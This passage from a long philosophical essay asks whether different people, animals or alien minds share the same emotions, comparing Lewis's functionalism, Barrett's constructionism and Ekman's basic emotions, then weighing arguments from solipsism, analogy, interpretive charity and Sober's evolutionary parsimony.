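The same reasoning applies to fear. If the smell of bread puts a man in the physical state that is usually fear in humans, and he responds by happily doing sums, he is still afraid on Lewis's account. Two people share fear by being in the same kind of physical state, but a person and an octopus share it by being in different physical states that each play the role of fear in their own species.

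This solution requires choosing a population for each sufferer. Lewis suggested that it should perhaps be us, because "pain" is our word. He also wanted the population to be a natural kind, such as a species, and to include the sufferer, preferably as a typical member. The madman is an atypical member of our population, and the Martian belongs to a different one, in which it is typical.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a more disturbing objection in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). On Lewis's account, whether the madman is in pain depends on facts about other people, so it seems that someone could end his pain by killing enough of them, without changing anything in him. That is very hard to believe about either pain or terror.

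Adolphs and Andler face a similar problem, because they make a creature's emotions depend on its history. They can accept it more easily, since they set feelings aside for practical reasons and make no claim about what emotions ultimately are. Lewis, by contrast, held that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of how they feel.

Some philosophers object that a description of roles leaves out what an experience is like. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replies that knowing what an experience is like is an ability, not information. On his view, someone who has never tasted Vegemite cannot recognise or imagine the taste, but she is not missing any further fact. Lewis concedes that his side would be wrong if two cases could be alike in everything a materialist or functionalist describes and still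 differ in some other way, as people who believe in swapped feelings claim they can.

### Is the view too loose to test?

Barrett objects that functionalists decide what an emotion is for and then treat their decision as a discovery. An experimenter who shocks a rat and measures how long it freezes learns about fear only if she already assumes that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing. Each emotion also seems to have several functions. People get angry to overcome an obstacle, win a competition, look powerful or deal with an insult, and Barrett thinks researchers pick whichever function suits their experiment. When the evidence goes against their view, functionalists can propose finer categories of emotion or ask for better experiments, so she concludes that nobody could refute it.

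Adolphs thinks that researchers can start with rough concepts and improve them. A hissing cat might be afraid or angry, and the hiss alone doesn't show which, but a researcher can change the situation and see what the cat does next. He adds that someone who wants to learn about planets should look through a telescope, not study what people think planets are. Barrett answers that astronomers rely on concepts too, citing Pluto's demotion to a dwarf planet. But the demotion changed only Pluto's classification, not its orbit, which astronomers still had to discover.

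Barrett is right about functionalism as a general approach. Adolphs and Andler say they are not offering a theory of emotion, and no experiment can refute a recommendation to look for functional states. Narrower claims are easier to test, such as their suggestion that the brain systems for fear may work over shorter periods than those for sadness.

Engineers can test proposed roles as well. Scheutz's *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* sets out a programme for defining the roles of affective states in robots and evaluating them by experiment. For instance, one could run the vacuum cleaner with and without its danger number and see which version breaks down sooner. This would show whether the state is useful to the robot, but not whether it should be called "fear".

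The most important claim to test is that a single state links the triggers to the responses. If a crab has such a state, a gull's shadow should change how the crab responds to a vibration, and anything that calms the crab should weaken its defences together. If its defences strengthen and weaken independently, the crab does not have fear in the functionalist's sense.

Barrett suspects that something like this is true of people. She points out that different neural circuits control freezing, fleeing and attacking, and that observers call all three fear. The functionalist can reply that one state might drive several circuits, but then has to show that the defences change together. Unfamiliar facial expressions under threat would not alone be strong evidence against the universality of fear, but a human society in which the defences did not change together would be, even if fear's role were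 defined fairly coarsely.

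## The view that emotions are constructed from concepts

Constructionists think that a state is fear because the brain groups it with past events under a learned concept. They think no behaviour or bodily change is fear in itself, so finding that freezing, fleeing and attacking strengthen and weaken independently would not count against their view.

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is the most detailed version of this view. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, compare emotion with memory. Psychologists broadly agree that someone who remembers a birthday party is reconstructing it from pieces, not replaying a recording. Barrett thinks brains construct emotions too, automatically and all the time.

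### From regulating the body to feeling afraid

According to Barrett, the brain's main job is to manage the body's energy. Preparing for a need is more efficient than correcting a shortage, so the brain raises blood pressure as a person stands up, for example, rather than after she feels faint. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation allostasis.

The brain receives only the effects of events and has to infer their causes to prepare for what comes next. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) gives the example of a sudden rhythmic patter, which the brain attributes to a pigeon taking off on an open street in daylight, but to a stranger's footsteps in a dim alley at night.

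Suppose a woman hears the patter in the alley. Barrett's theory implies roughly this sequence:

1. Her brain reassembles pieces of past events that resemble this one in some way that matters now. The events may have no sights or sounds in common. A dog that chased her, a skidding car and a news report about a mugging might belong together only because in each case the aim was to avoid harm.
2. This temporary category contains several things she could do next. Her brain starts to prepare for them by adjusting her heart, lungs and other organs to support the movements.
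3. Copies of the commands go to the sensory parts of her brain, where they act as predictions of what she is about to see, hear and feel.
4. Signals from her eyes, ears and body arrive and favour one of the predictions, which becomes what she does and experiences. If a pigeon flies past instead, her brain can correct the prediction and learn from the error.

If the past events are ones she has learned to group as fear, the result is an instance of fear.

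Most people would put these steps in a different order, saying that she hears footsteps, feels afraid and then speeds up. In Nautilus' *How Does Your Brain Know a Cat Is a Cat?*, a 2026 interview with Barrett and her fellow neuroscientist Earl Miller, Miller says that people run from a bear first and feel scared afterwards, because anyone who waited for the feeling would get eaten. Basic-emotion theorists can agree, since Ekman's automatic appraisal also starts an emotion before the person is aware of it. They disagree with Barrett about where the response comes from. Ekman thinks the footsteps triggered a fear program that the woman inherited, whereas Barrett thinks the woman's brain assembled the response from her past and could not have made it fear without the concept of fear.

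Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, extend this mechanism from emotions to categories of every kind. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin enter the cortex through areas with many small, sparsely connected neurons and move towards areas with fewer, larger and better-connected ones. The signals lose detail on the way, leaving a summary. Barrett and Miller propose that predictions travel in the opposite direction, starting as a summary and gaining detail. The anatomy, much of it from macaques, is good evidence that the cortex compresses signals. It has little bearing on whether fear is learned, because an inherited fear program could exist beneath the cortex even if the cortex works this way.

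### One racing heart

Suppose an actor's heart is racing as he waits in the wings. If his brain groups this moment with the times he forgot his lines, he is afraid, and he keeps checking the script. If it groups the moment with football matches and first dates, he is excited and can't wait to go on. If half the cast has flu, his brain may group the moment with last winter's fever, in which case he feels ill and looks for a chair.

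Barrett argues that each category comes with its own plan for the body, rather than being a label the actor picks for a single bodily state. His heart may slow down if he is looking for a chair and speed up further if he is about to run on stage.

In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett describes having coffee with a man who did not interest her. Her face flushed and her stomach fluttered, so she decided that she must be attracted to him. She went home, threw up and spent a week in bed with flu. On her theory, she really was attracted to him at the time, even though a virus caused the flushing. A defender of affect programs would say that she was never attracted to him and had misread her symptoms.

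### How this differs from Russell's core affect account

Barrett's theory is easy to confuse with the one the psychologist James Russell published in 2003. Russell starts from core affect, a person's current mix of valence and arousal. Everyone always has some core affect, much as everyone has a body temperature, and it need not be about anything. When core affect changes sharply, the person usually looks for a cause, evaluates the situation and acts, but each of these can occur without the others. If the episode is close enough to her mental script for fear, she may classify it as fear.

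Russell thinks the ingredients of an emotional episode do not depend on how it is classified. Barrett proposed a related view in 2006, that people turn affect into emotion by categorising it. She now thinks that categorising starts first and shapes the action, the heartbeat and the affect. Neither thinks valence and arousal are enough to explain an emotion, though critics often attribute that view to constructionists.

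On Russell's account, two people with different scripts could go through much the same episode and differ only in how they classify it, whereas Barrett's account implies that their different concepts would have produced different episodes.

### A population without an essence

Barrett takes her model of an emotion category from evolutionary biology. Before Darwin, naturalists commonly thought of a species as a fixed type. Darwin treated the variation among individuals as real and the type as an abstraction, which the biologist Ernst Mayr later called population thinking. Barrett and Lida compare the typical instance of an emotion to the average size of an American household, which was 2.53 people in 2020, although no actual household has 2.53 people.

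On this view, fear of a bee sting, fear on a rollercoaster and fear of rejection by a lover need not share a heart rate, an expression or a pattern of brain activity. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and the anger may be pleasant. Barrett and Lida also expect that different sets of neurons can produce the same instance of an emotion. They point out that when scientists remove a gene from an animal species, up to 30 percent of individuals may still show the trait the gene normally helps produce.

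Conversely, one physical sign can belong to many emotions. Barrett illustrates this in *Context Reconsidered* with a photograph of Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open. In close-up, Williams seems to be screaming in terror.

Barrett denies that instances of fear share the common core that Ekman claims for them. Barrett and Lida say that, from a constructionist perspective, it is not meaningful to ask what makes them all fear. That reply is unsatisfying, because asking whether two people share an emotion is very similar.

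The comparison with species suggests a better answer. Finches vary, but they all descend from earlier finches. Instances of fear also have a kind of ancestry if a brain assembles each one from earlier ones and each generation learns the concept from the one before. Two sisters' fears would then be closely related, even if they looked very different. Two peoples with no history of contact would have separate lineages of fear, so any resemblance would need another explanation, such as similar bodies and dangers.

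### What constructionists still count as universal

Barrett and Lida deny that humans have a single set of universal emotion categories. They also deny that any facial movement, change in heart rate or pattern of neural firing has an inborn emotional meaning. They do think that the neural processes that create categories are universal, and that culture everywhere influences which categories people learn.

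*Affect is universal*, a set of notes to Barrett's book, also treats valence as universal and, with slightly less confidence, arousal. Every language that researchers have examined has words for feeling good and feeling bad. People in eleven places, including Haiti, Estonia and Vietnam, have judged how similar emotion words are, and statistical analysis of their judgments recovers both valence and arousal. The same two properties describe over five million tweets by European, Asian and North American users, but all the tweets were in English. Much of this evidence concerns words, so it shows how people sort feelings more directly than what they feel.

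People have to learn everything more specific. Barrett and Lida cite evidence that young children can learn a new way to categorise facial movements after as little as 12 minutes of experience. They think words help, because hearing "angry" in very different situations encourages a child to look for what those situations have in common.

The evidence on words is mixed, however. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Giving them labels did not help them learn. Van Heijst and colleagues also knew of no experiments that had tested Barrett's theory on infants. This is an important gap, because the theory seems to imply that a newborn can feel bad but cannot yet be afraid. (Barrett says something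 similar about any animal without emotion concepts.)

### Emotions on Ifaluk and Tahiti

If concepts make emotions, people with different concepts should have different emotions, and anthropologists have certainly found different concepts.

Catherine Lutz lived on Ifaluk, an atoll in Micronesia, in the late 1970s and described the islanders' emotion words in *Unnatural Emotions* (1988). *Song* means justified anger at someone who has broken a moral rule, for example by failing to share. The islanders have other words for the irritability of a sick person and for frustration at a series of small annoyances. They approve of *song* but distrust *ker*, a lively happiness, because someone in that state may misbehave. When Lutz smiled at a little girl who was showing off, a woman told Lutz to stop smiling because the girl might think Lutz was not *song*.

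Robert Levy, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, reported in *Tahitians* (1973) that the people he studied had 46 words for kinds of anger but no clear word for sadness. Someone who had lost a partner might report feeling heavy or tired and blame illness or a spirit. Levy called sadness "hypocognized" among Tahitians, meaning that their culture gave them few ideas for thinking about it.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka used this kind of evidence to criticize psychologists' lists of basic emotions. She argued that English emotion words reflect one language's way of sorting feelings, and that Polish has no exact equivalent of "disgust". If Polish speakers had drawn up the list, it might have been different. But she also holds that all languages have a word for "feel", a way to describe feelings as good or bad, and words that overlap in meaning with "afraid" and "angry".

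In *Between Us* (2022), the psychologist Batja Mesquita argues that Westerners tend to think of emotions as states inside a person, whereas people in many other cultures think of them as happening between people. On Ifaluk, one person's *song* (justified anger) is supposed to produce *metagu*, a kind of fear, in the person who did wrong. If an emotion is partly an interaction between people, a researcher who measures only one person's heart rate will miss much of it.

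The standard reply is that people can have an emotion without having a word for it. English speakers presumably enjoyed their rivals' embarrassments before they borrowed the word "Schadenfreude". Levy himself thought that the bereaved Tahitians were sad but did not recognise what they felt as sadness.

Schadenfreude is not much of a problem for constructionists. They can accept that people feel it without having a word for it, because their theory requires a concept, not a word, and a brain can make a new concept by combining others. Barrett points out in the Nautilus interview that people know what Medusa is without having met her, because they know about snakes and monsters.

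Tahitian sadness is a harder case. Barrett would have to say that the bereaved man felt unpleasant and tired, and that his brain made this an instance of illness. But if his heaviness began when his partner left, kept his thoughts on her and lifted when she came back, it did much of what sadness does in an English speaker, and a functionalist would call it sadness. His concept could still have changed what he did next, since someone who thinks he is ill may look for a healer instead of company. Interviews like Levy's are much better evidence about people's concepts than about the states they apply them to, so they cannot show how much of the man's state was the same as an English speaker's sadness.

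### Byrnes's proposed reconciliation

The two camps may be describing different things. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that each is right to reject the position it attacks. Ekman attacks the idea that facial expressions are nothing but social convention, which any correlation across cultures between expressions and situations would refute. Barrett attacks the idea that everyday concepts like "anger" correspond perfectly to inborn behavioural programs, which any imperfection in that correlation would refute. Byrnes thinks this is why both camps can visit remote societies and conclude that the evidence supports them.

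In Byrnes's own account, groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem run inherited behaviours such as vomiting, laughing, disgust reactions and the Duchenne smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth. The cortex learns concepts, including emotion concepts, during a person's life. Byrnes thinks Ekman is mostly trying to talk about the behaviours and Barrett about the concepts.

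Byrnes compares emotions to parts of the body. People everywhere have the same large-scale anatomy, but they don't all divide it up the same way. Speakers of one Amazonian language have words for the hand, for a stretch of the middle back, and for the bump that the thumb muscles make on the palm. (English calls the bump the "thenar eminence", but few people know the term.) Nobody concludes from this that Amazonians have different hands. Byrnes adds that an anatomy textbook would be very annoying if its chapter on hand bones kept returning to the cultural origins of the concept of a hand.

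Byrnes recognises that the comparison is imperfect. Learning a name for the bump on your palm doesn't change the bump, but someone who learns that bereaved people get sleepy may become sleepy when bereaved. He accepts that inherited behaviours help to train the brain's predictions and that those predictions can help to trigger the behaviours. A person may cry partly because her brain has learned to expect crying in such a situation. He still considers the behaviours a fairly self-contained subject.

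According to Byrnes, Barrett replied that he had caricatured what she means by the classical view, and that she also rejects some weaker claims. She has been firmer with van Heijst and colleagues, who made a similar proposal. They suggested that basic emotion theories explain emotions, as bodily responses that promote survival, while Barrett's theory explains feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, answer that this division misrepresents their theory and that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable". Van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, accept that the theories are fundamentally different but argue that they can complement each other because they focus on different features and address different questions.

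### What they still disagree about

This dispute is only partly about the word "emotion". According to Byrnes, Barrett accepts that vomiting, freezing, running and fainting are innate in all humans. She objects to calling any set of these behaviours fear before a brain has categorised it. Byrnes partly agrees. In a comment under his post, he says that Ekman distinguished members of a "family" of fearful experiences but should have gone further and said that they are not really a family. If that is right, people share many inherited behaviours but not an inherited fear program. Accepting this would mean giving up much of what Ekman wanted to defend.

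Byrnes and Barrett also disagree about what makes it true that someone is angry. Byrnes thinks "angry" can describe a cluster of states defined by hormones, activity in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the surrounding circumstances. A baby could be in such a state without having a concept of anger. Barrett thinks the similarity that makes these states anger exists only in relation to a brain that can construct it.

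Researchers could test part of this by checking whether these bodily and brainstem states form the same few clusters in people with very different emotion concepts, and whether the clusters predict what people do next. If both were true, something universal would correspond to anger, whatever we called it. If the clusters instead varied with people's concepts, the comparison with anatomy would fail, because learning a different concept would have changed the thing it described.

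Barrett and Lida ask how far the opposing view can be stretched before it fails. The question is fair, because display rules can explain away a lot of contrary evidence, but their own theory can also be stretched a long way. They say that studies that assume distinct emotion types cannot rigorously test constructionist hypotheses, and that the existing evidence fits their view, including the findings that support their opponents. The theory's claim most open to refutation is that there is no fear without a concept of fear. It would count heavily against this claim if infants who had not yet learned the concept responded to threats with a coordinated pattern that was specific to fear and much like an adult's.

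## Solipsism and parsimony as reasons to presume sameness

Two women grip their armrests as their plane drops through turbulence. Each would say that she was afraid, and each probably assumes that the other feels much as she does, though neither has checked. The three views disagree about what the women would need to have in common for this assumption to be true. Another question is who has the burden of proof. Perhaps we may presume that their fear is the same until someone finds a difference, or perhaps anyone who believes in shared emotions has to make the case first.

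### The argument from solipsism

Solipsists hold that the only mind anyone can know to exist is her own. Almost nobody accepts this, and one argument for presuming sameness depends on our rejecting it:

1. Nobody can observe another person's feelings.
2. If that alone justified one passenger in doubting that the other's fear is like hers, it would also justify her in doubting that the other has a mind.
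3. It does not justify her in doubting that the other has a mind.
4. So it does not justify her in doubting that the other's fear is like hers, and anyone who doubts this needs better grounds.

Premise 1 would hold even if we had telepathy. The philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out that if I came to have your experience, it would be mine, so I would still have to ask whether it matched yours.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only one bad reason for doubting that the two fears are alike. It gives no positive reason to think they are, and it does not apply if someone points to a difference between the passengers' brains or upbringings.

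Premise 2 treats two doubts as if rejecting either meant rejecting both. The philosopher Anita Avramides separates them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* explains. A "thin" doubt is about what another person is thinking or feeling, and everyone sometimes has such doubts. A "thick" doubt is about whether other people think or feel anything, or are just automata that move as we do.

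In the seventeenth century, Nicolas Malebranche assumed that other people had minds but asked whether they had the same sensations as he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought God had probably arranged for the same physical conditions to produce the same sensations in everyone. He still concluded that we cannot know another person's sensations, because people's eyes, ears and tongues differ so much. Avramides (2023) adds in *Notes to Other Minds* that he was more confident about other people's thoughts. Malebranche is not a counterexample to premise 2, since he did not doubt only because sensations are unobservable. But his appeal to differences in sense organs shows how easily a doubter can find the better grounds that the argument demands.

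The reasons for rejecting solipsism may also give little support to the claim that other minds are like ours. Many philosophers think we should believe in other minds because they best explain how other people behave. Robert Pargetter, who defended this argument in 1984, considered three rival explanations and dismissed them all as implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that only my behaviour has mental causes, and that other people's mental states are entirely different in nature from mine. However, the last is much harder to dismiss on the evidence of behaviour. We can explain the other passenger's grip on the armrest very well by saying that she is in a state that danger causes and that makes people brace themselves, however that state feels to her.

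A defender of premise 2 can reply that the grip would look the same if she felt nothing at all. If the fact that a different feeling would fit everything we can see is a reason to doubt that her fear is the same, we have a similar reason to doubt that she feels anything. This is a fair reply, but it would be more surprising if she felt nothing than if her fear felt somewhat different. If one passenger had the only mind, she would be an exception among more than eight billion people, whereas a difference between the two passengers' fears would only require that people vary, as they do in height and sense of smell. It is therefore much more reasonable to doubt that their fears are exactly alike than to doubt that both women have minds.

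In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that certain principles guide our perception although nobody can prove them, and that we don't need to prove them. One is that other people have life and intelligence. Another is that certain features of the face, sounds of the voice and gestures indicate certain thoughts and dispositions. Few people would question the first of these, but the second is close to the claim that Ekman later travelled to New Guinea to test, and we should not simply presume a claim that needs testing.

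### Reasoning from one's own case

In 1865, John Stuart Mill gave what became the standard argument for other minds. He argued that other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings, so they have feelings too. This argument from analogy would support the claim that other people's feelings are like mine, as well as the claim that they have feelings, because it attributes to them what I find in myself.

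The usual objection to inferring that others share one's emotions is that it generalises from one case. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, compares two things a person might notice about himself, that he has a belly button and that he owns a purple bow tie. It seems sensible to conclude that other people have belly buttons and silly to conclude that they own purple bow ties. The inference therefore needs a reason to think that fear is more like the belly button.

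Ayer replied that I have observed my feelings and behaviour together on countless occasions, not just once. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* explains that this does not help because all of those occasions involve one body, so they are compatible with other bodies behaving the same way without having feelings.

Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson defended the argument differently, holding that one case is enough if it establishes a causal link. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one sample of a pure salt does not need a thousand more samples. Hyslop later argued that the link has to run from brain states to feelings. If I infer your feelings from your behaviour, I assume that similar effects have similar causes, which is often false. A smoke alarm, for example, makes the same noise for burnt toast as for a house fire. It is safer to assume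 that similar causes have similar effects, so that if a brain state produces fear in me, a similar one will produce a similar fear in you.

Hyslop's version is better, but it makes the similarity of two people's feelings depend on the similarity of their brains, and researchers have measured many differences between people's brains. The argument supports a close match between two people's feelings of fear only to the extent that those differences do not affect fear.

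Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether "the same as mine" means anything when said of another person's experience. Suppose I explain your pain by saying that you have just what I have so often had. Wittgenstein thought this was like explaining "5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here at 5 o'clock. On Earth we have a rule for telling the time, based on where the sun is in the sky, but we have no such rule for the sun itself. We need a rule for "the same fear" too. Each of the three views of emotion includes one (the same inherited program, the same role or the same concept), but it is harder to say what would make two feelings the same.

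### Do we have to assume sameness to understand anyone?

Another argument for presuming sameness comes from translation. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson argued that nobody could learn an unfamiliar language without assuming that its speakers are mostly right about the world. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If a man says the same unknown word whenever it rains, an interpreter can take it to mean "rain" only if she assumes that he believes it is raining.

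In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a variation: the interpreter should assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world in much the same way as hers, even if this means those people are sometimes wrong. Suppose a guest at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The party's only martini drinker is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. If we were only trying to make the guest's remark true, we would take it to be about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks we should take it as an understandable mistake about the man with the water.

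A researcher interpreting an unfamiliar language will translate a word as "fear" only if its speakers use it for a state that is caused by danger and makes them want to escape. If she found a people whose "fear" came from good news and made them sing, she would conclude that she had mistranslated the word. The claim that basic emotions are universal might therefore seem untestable, since she would treat any evidence against it as a mistranslation.

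Interpretation could never show that a people's whole mental life was unlike ours, because we could not translate what such people said. Presuming sameness can also bias interpretation in particular cases. Levy reasoned much as Grandy recommends when he judged that bereaved Tahitians were sad, although they spoke of illness. He may well have been right, but an interpreter who always expects sadness after a loss will tend to find it.

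However, charity requires only that people agree on most things. If an interpreter and a group of islanders agree about fish, canoes and rain, she can learn their language and then discover that they have no word or state much like anger. She can also use separate evidence for translating and for testing. For instance, she could translate a word by asking which events cause the state it names, and then look at what people's faces and hearts do when they are in that state. If she had used their faces to choose the translation, she would already expect the faces to match.

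Charity is also a principle about making sense of what people believe, want and say, so it gives very little reason to presume anything about a newborn, and none to presume that two people who understand each other perfectly well have matching feelings.

### One sadness or billions?

One might also presume that emotions are the same because this is the simpler hypothesis. In an online discussion of this question, one person thought that people's emotions are basically similar. The other asked how anyone could know, since we observe only the consequences of someone else's emotion.

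The believer admitted that there might be billions of different emotions that people call "sadness". If nobody ever had more than one of them, nobody would notice. But without evidence for this, the believer preferred to assume that there was only one. It is simpler to suppose that a brain has the same set of emotions throughout its life than that its emotions keep changing and its memories change to match. The believer thought it was similarly simpler to suppose that two brains with the same architecture have the same set.

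The believer had once been wrong about grief, however. Before losing anyone close, the believer had assumed that grieving people felt ordinary sadness and called it "grief" because someone had died. Then someone the believer loved died, and grief turned out to be a different feeling. The doubter saw this as evidence against the presumption of sameness, but the believer still thought sadness was shared and saw only a reason to add grief, and perhaps a parent's love for a child, to the list of emotions.

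I think the grief example supports the believer slightly more than the doubter. It shows that a person can lack an emotion that others have and mistake theirs for one she knows. But when the believer finally felt grief, she recognised it as what the others had been going through, which is some evidence that they had felt the same emotion.

The doubter's better point was that people's brains differ in architecture. The doubter guessed that they vary about as much as faces do. If so, a common mapping that pairs each emotion in one mind with the same emotion in another would only be approximate, but it could still be a good one. Noses differ, but we can easily tell which part of a stranger's face is the nose. If emotions vary in the same way, two people's fears can differ in detail and both still be fear. The mapping would fail if some people lacked an emotion altogether, or had one that the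 rest of us lack.

This does happen with mental imagery. *Generalizing From One Example* (Scott Alexander, 2009) describes a debate in the late 1800s about whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. Francis Galton settled it by giving people detailed surveys. About 3 percent could form no mental images, while about 5 percent had images as vivid as sight. People with and without mental images had assumed that everyone else was like them, and some of those without had invented far-fetched explanations of why others claimed to have them. Alexander's professor, David Berman, called this assumption the typical mind fallacy.

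Galton's result is a good reason to be less confident that other people's emotions are like our own. People with mental imagery and people without it had all their lives presumed that others were like them, and they were wrong. But Galton found the difference just by asking detailed questions. If people's fears differed as much as their imagery does, a similar survey should reveal some sign of it, unless the difference had no effect on what people say, as in the imagined cases of swapped feelings.

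### Why common ancestry matters

The believer assumed that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, but did not explain why. Sober offers a reason that applies to minds with a common ancestor.

Sober starts from the point that an observation supports a hypothesis only against a background of other assumptions. The statistician I. J. Good showed that seeing a black raven can count against the claim that all ravens are black, though it seems obvious that it would support it. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Sober's "Evolution and the problem of other minds"* (2003) gives a version of Good's example. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world,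 so seeing a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

The one-case objection has the same weakness. Suppose I draw a thousand green balls from one urn. I learn nothing about a second urn if it was filled independently, but if both were filled from the same sack, even one green ball is evidence about the second. The inference depends on how the urns are related, and Sober argues that common ancestry relates minds as the sack relates the urns.

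Suppose a person and a dog both tremble and hide after a loud bang. In the person, a mechanism M, which we call fear, causes this behaviour. In the dog, the cause might be M or another mechanism, A. Biologists who reconstruct family trees generally prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer evolutionary changes. If the earliest ancestors had neither mechanism and the dog has M, M may have evolved just once, before the two lineages split. If the dog has A, at least two changes must have occurred, one to M and one to A.

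Sober shows that this advantage depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Changes needed if the dog has M | Changes needed if the dog has A |
|---|---|---|
| Both inherited the behaviour, and the earliest ancestors had neither M nor A | 1 | 2 |
| The behaviour evolved separately in each lineage | 2 | 2 |
| Different brain states are known to produce it in each | 2 | 2 |
| The earliest ancestors already had A | 1 | 1 |

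Parsimony does not support every comparison between people and animals. Certain ants raid other colonies and enslave their occupants, but this behaviour evolved separately in ants and people, so parsimony gives us no reason to think that ants have a slaveholder's motives.

The last row matters most for emotions. Someone who agrees with LeDoux that the feeling is the essence of an emotion could suppose that early mammals trembled and hid without feeling afraid, and that the feeling evolved later in our own lineage. The feeling could also have evolved earlier, in an ancestor we share with dogs. Each account requires one change, so counting changes cannot settle which happened.

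The case for presuming sameness is much stronger between two people, because they inherited the behaviour from the same ancestors and their brains share the same general plan. The argument that complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a species also makes it unlikely that some people have M and others have A.

### How much does my own case tell me?

Sober thinks that a hypothesis with fewer evolutionary changes is favored only because it makes what we observe more probable. He assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that two lineages evolve independently once they have split. It follows that my having M is more probable if you have M than if you have A.

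A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose our common ancestor had M with probability 0.5 and otherwise had A. Each lineage keeps the ancestor's mechanism with probability *r* and otherwise switches to the other one. There are two ways for us both to have M. Either the ancestor had it and both lineages kept it, which has probability 0.5*r*², or the ancestor had A and both lineages switched, which has probability 0.5(1 − *r*)². The probability that I have M is 0.5, so we divide by that:

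P(other has M, given that I do) = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If *r* is 0.9, the probability is 0.82. If *r* is 0.6, the probability is 0.52, barely above the 0.5 I would have guessed without knowing anything about myself. Lineages that split longer ago have had more time to change, so *r* will usually be highest for two people, lower for a person and a dog, and lowest for a person and an octopus.

Even when *r* is high, my having M does not guarantee that you probably have it too. Suppose *r* is 0.9 but the ancestor had M with a probability of only 0.1. The chance that any given descendant has M is then 0.18. Knowing that I have M raises the chance that you do to 0.5, which is a large increase but still only even odds. Sober accordingly claims only that my having M raises the probability that you do, and he does not say by how much.

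It is also unclear what M should be. The MIT handout says Sober never makes M or the behaviour very clear, and for emotions the choice of M makes a great difference. If M is some unpleasant state that danger causes, it has probably survived in most mammals. If M is the particular dread a passenger feels in turbulence, *r* could be much lower, even between people.

Sober's argument can cover feelings because it does not require M to cause the behaviour. M could be a by-product of a brain state, as long as being in that state is enough for having M. But people who believe that feelings could be swapped without any physical change would deny that the brain state is enough.

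### Morgan's canon and de Waal's reply

Comparative psychologists have long presumed difference instead. C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, a rule known as Morgan's canon. Under this rule, we should not say that the dog is afraid if a slow-fading startle response is enough to explain why it is still under the table.

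The canon makes us less likely to credit animals with states they lack, but more likely to deny them states they have. Sober points out that reducing one kind of error does not by itself justify a rule, since the opposite rule would reduce the other kind. How much each error matters depends on what we are doing. A vet deciding whether to give an animal a painkiller should worry more about missing real pain, while a company testing anxiety drugs on mice should worry more about attributing human anxiety to animals that lack it.

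Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis was that animals are just like us, and he wanted his canon to counteract it, although people often defend the canon as a principle of simplicity. The primatologist Frans de Waal agrees that this hypothesis is the simplest but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if chimpanzees and people behave alike, we should presume that they do so for the same reasons, especially since they are such close relatives. He calls the refusal to see human characteristics in animals "anthropodenial".

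Both sides can appeal to simplicity because they count different things. De Waal counts evolutionary changes in a family tree, while others count the mental states in a single animal. *Snipping or Editing?* describes how the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk use this second kind of simplicity in the dispute about whether chimpanzees understand one another's minds. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant one can see. It might form a belief about what the dominant chimpanzee is doing, then a belief about what the dominant chimpanzee is thinking, and then act. *Snipping or Editing?* explains that if the belief about behaviour is enough to explain the action, we can leave out the belief about thinking. *Ockham's Razor*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that people have used simplicity both to deny and to defend the claim that chimpanzees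 read minds.

Sober does not think that either kind of simplicity always takes precedence. In the later *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, Sober (2009) finds a role for something like Morgan's canon, a preference for models with only lower-level mental states, but only when they fit the data as well as the alternatives do. More generally, Sober (2022) holds in *Philosophy in Science* that parsimony has no unconditional justification but is often justified under assumptions that make sense for a particular problem.

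De Waal's argument also does not support claims that go beyond the behaviour animals share with us. A dog that hides from fireworks gives us some reason to think that it can be frightened by a bang, but not that it can dread next week's fireworks, because it could hide from this week's without being able to dread future ones. To test for dread, a researcher would need to find something that dogs would do only, or much more often, if they could dread a future event.

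### Minds with no common ancestor

If an alien evolved independently of life on Earth, my having M is no evidence about whether the alien has it. In the example with invented numbers, the alien's ancestor and mine would be separate, so the probability that the alien has M would stay at 0.5 whatever the value of *r*. Sober suspects that, without shared ancestry, nothing would justify reasoning from our own case to the alien's. Any evidence that the alien was afraid would have to come from its own behaviour and circumstances, much as functionalists recommend.

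Sober tentatively says the same about computers. People design a chess program to play good chess, and that gives us no reason to think it plays the way a person does.

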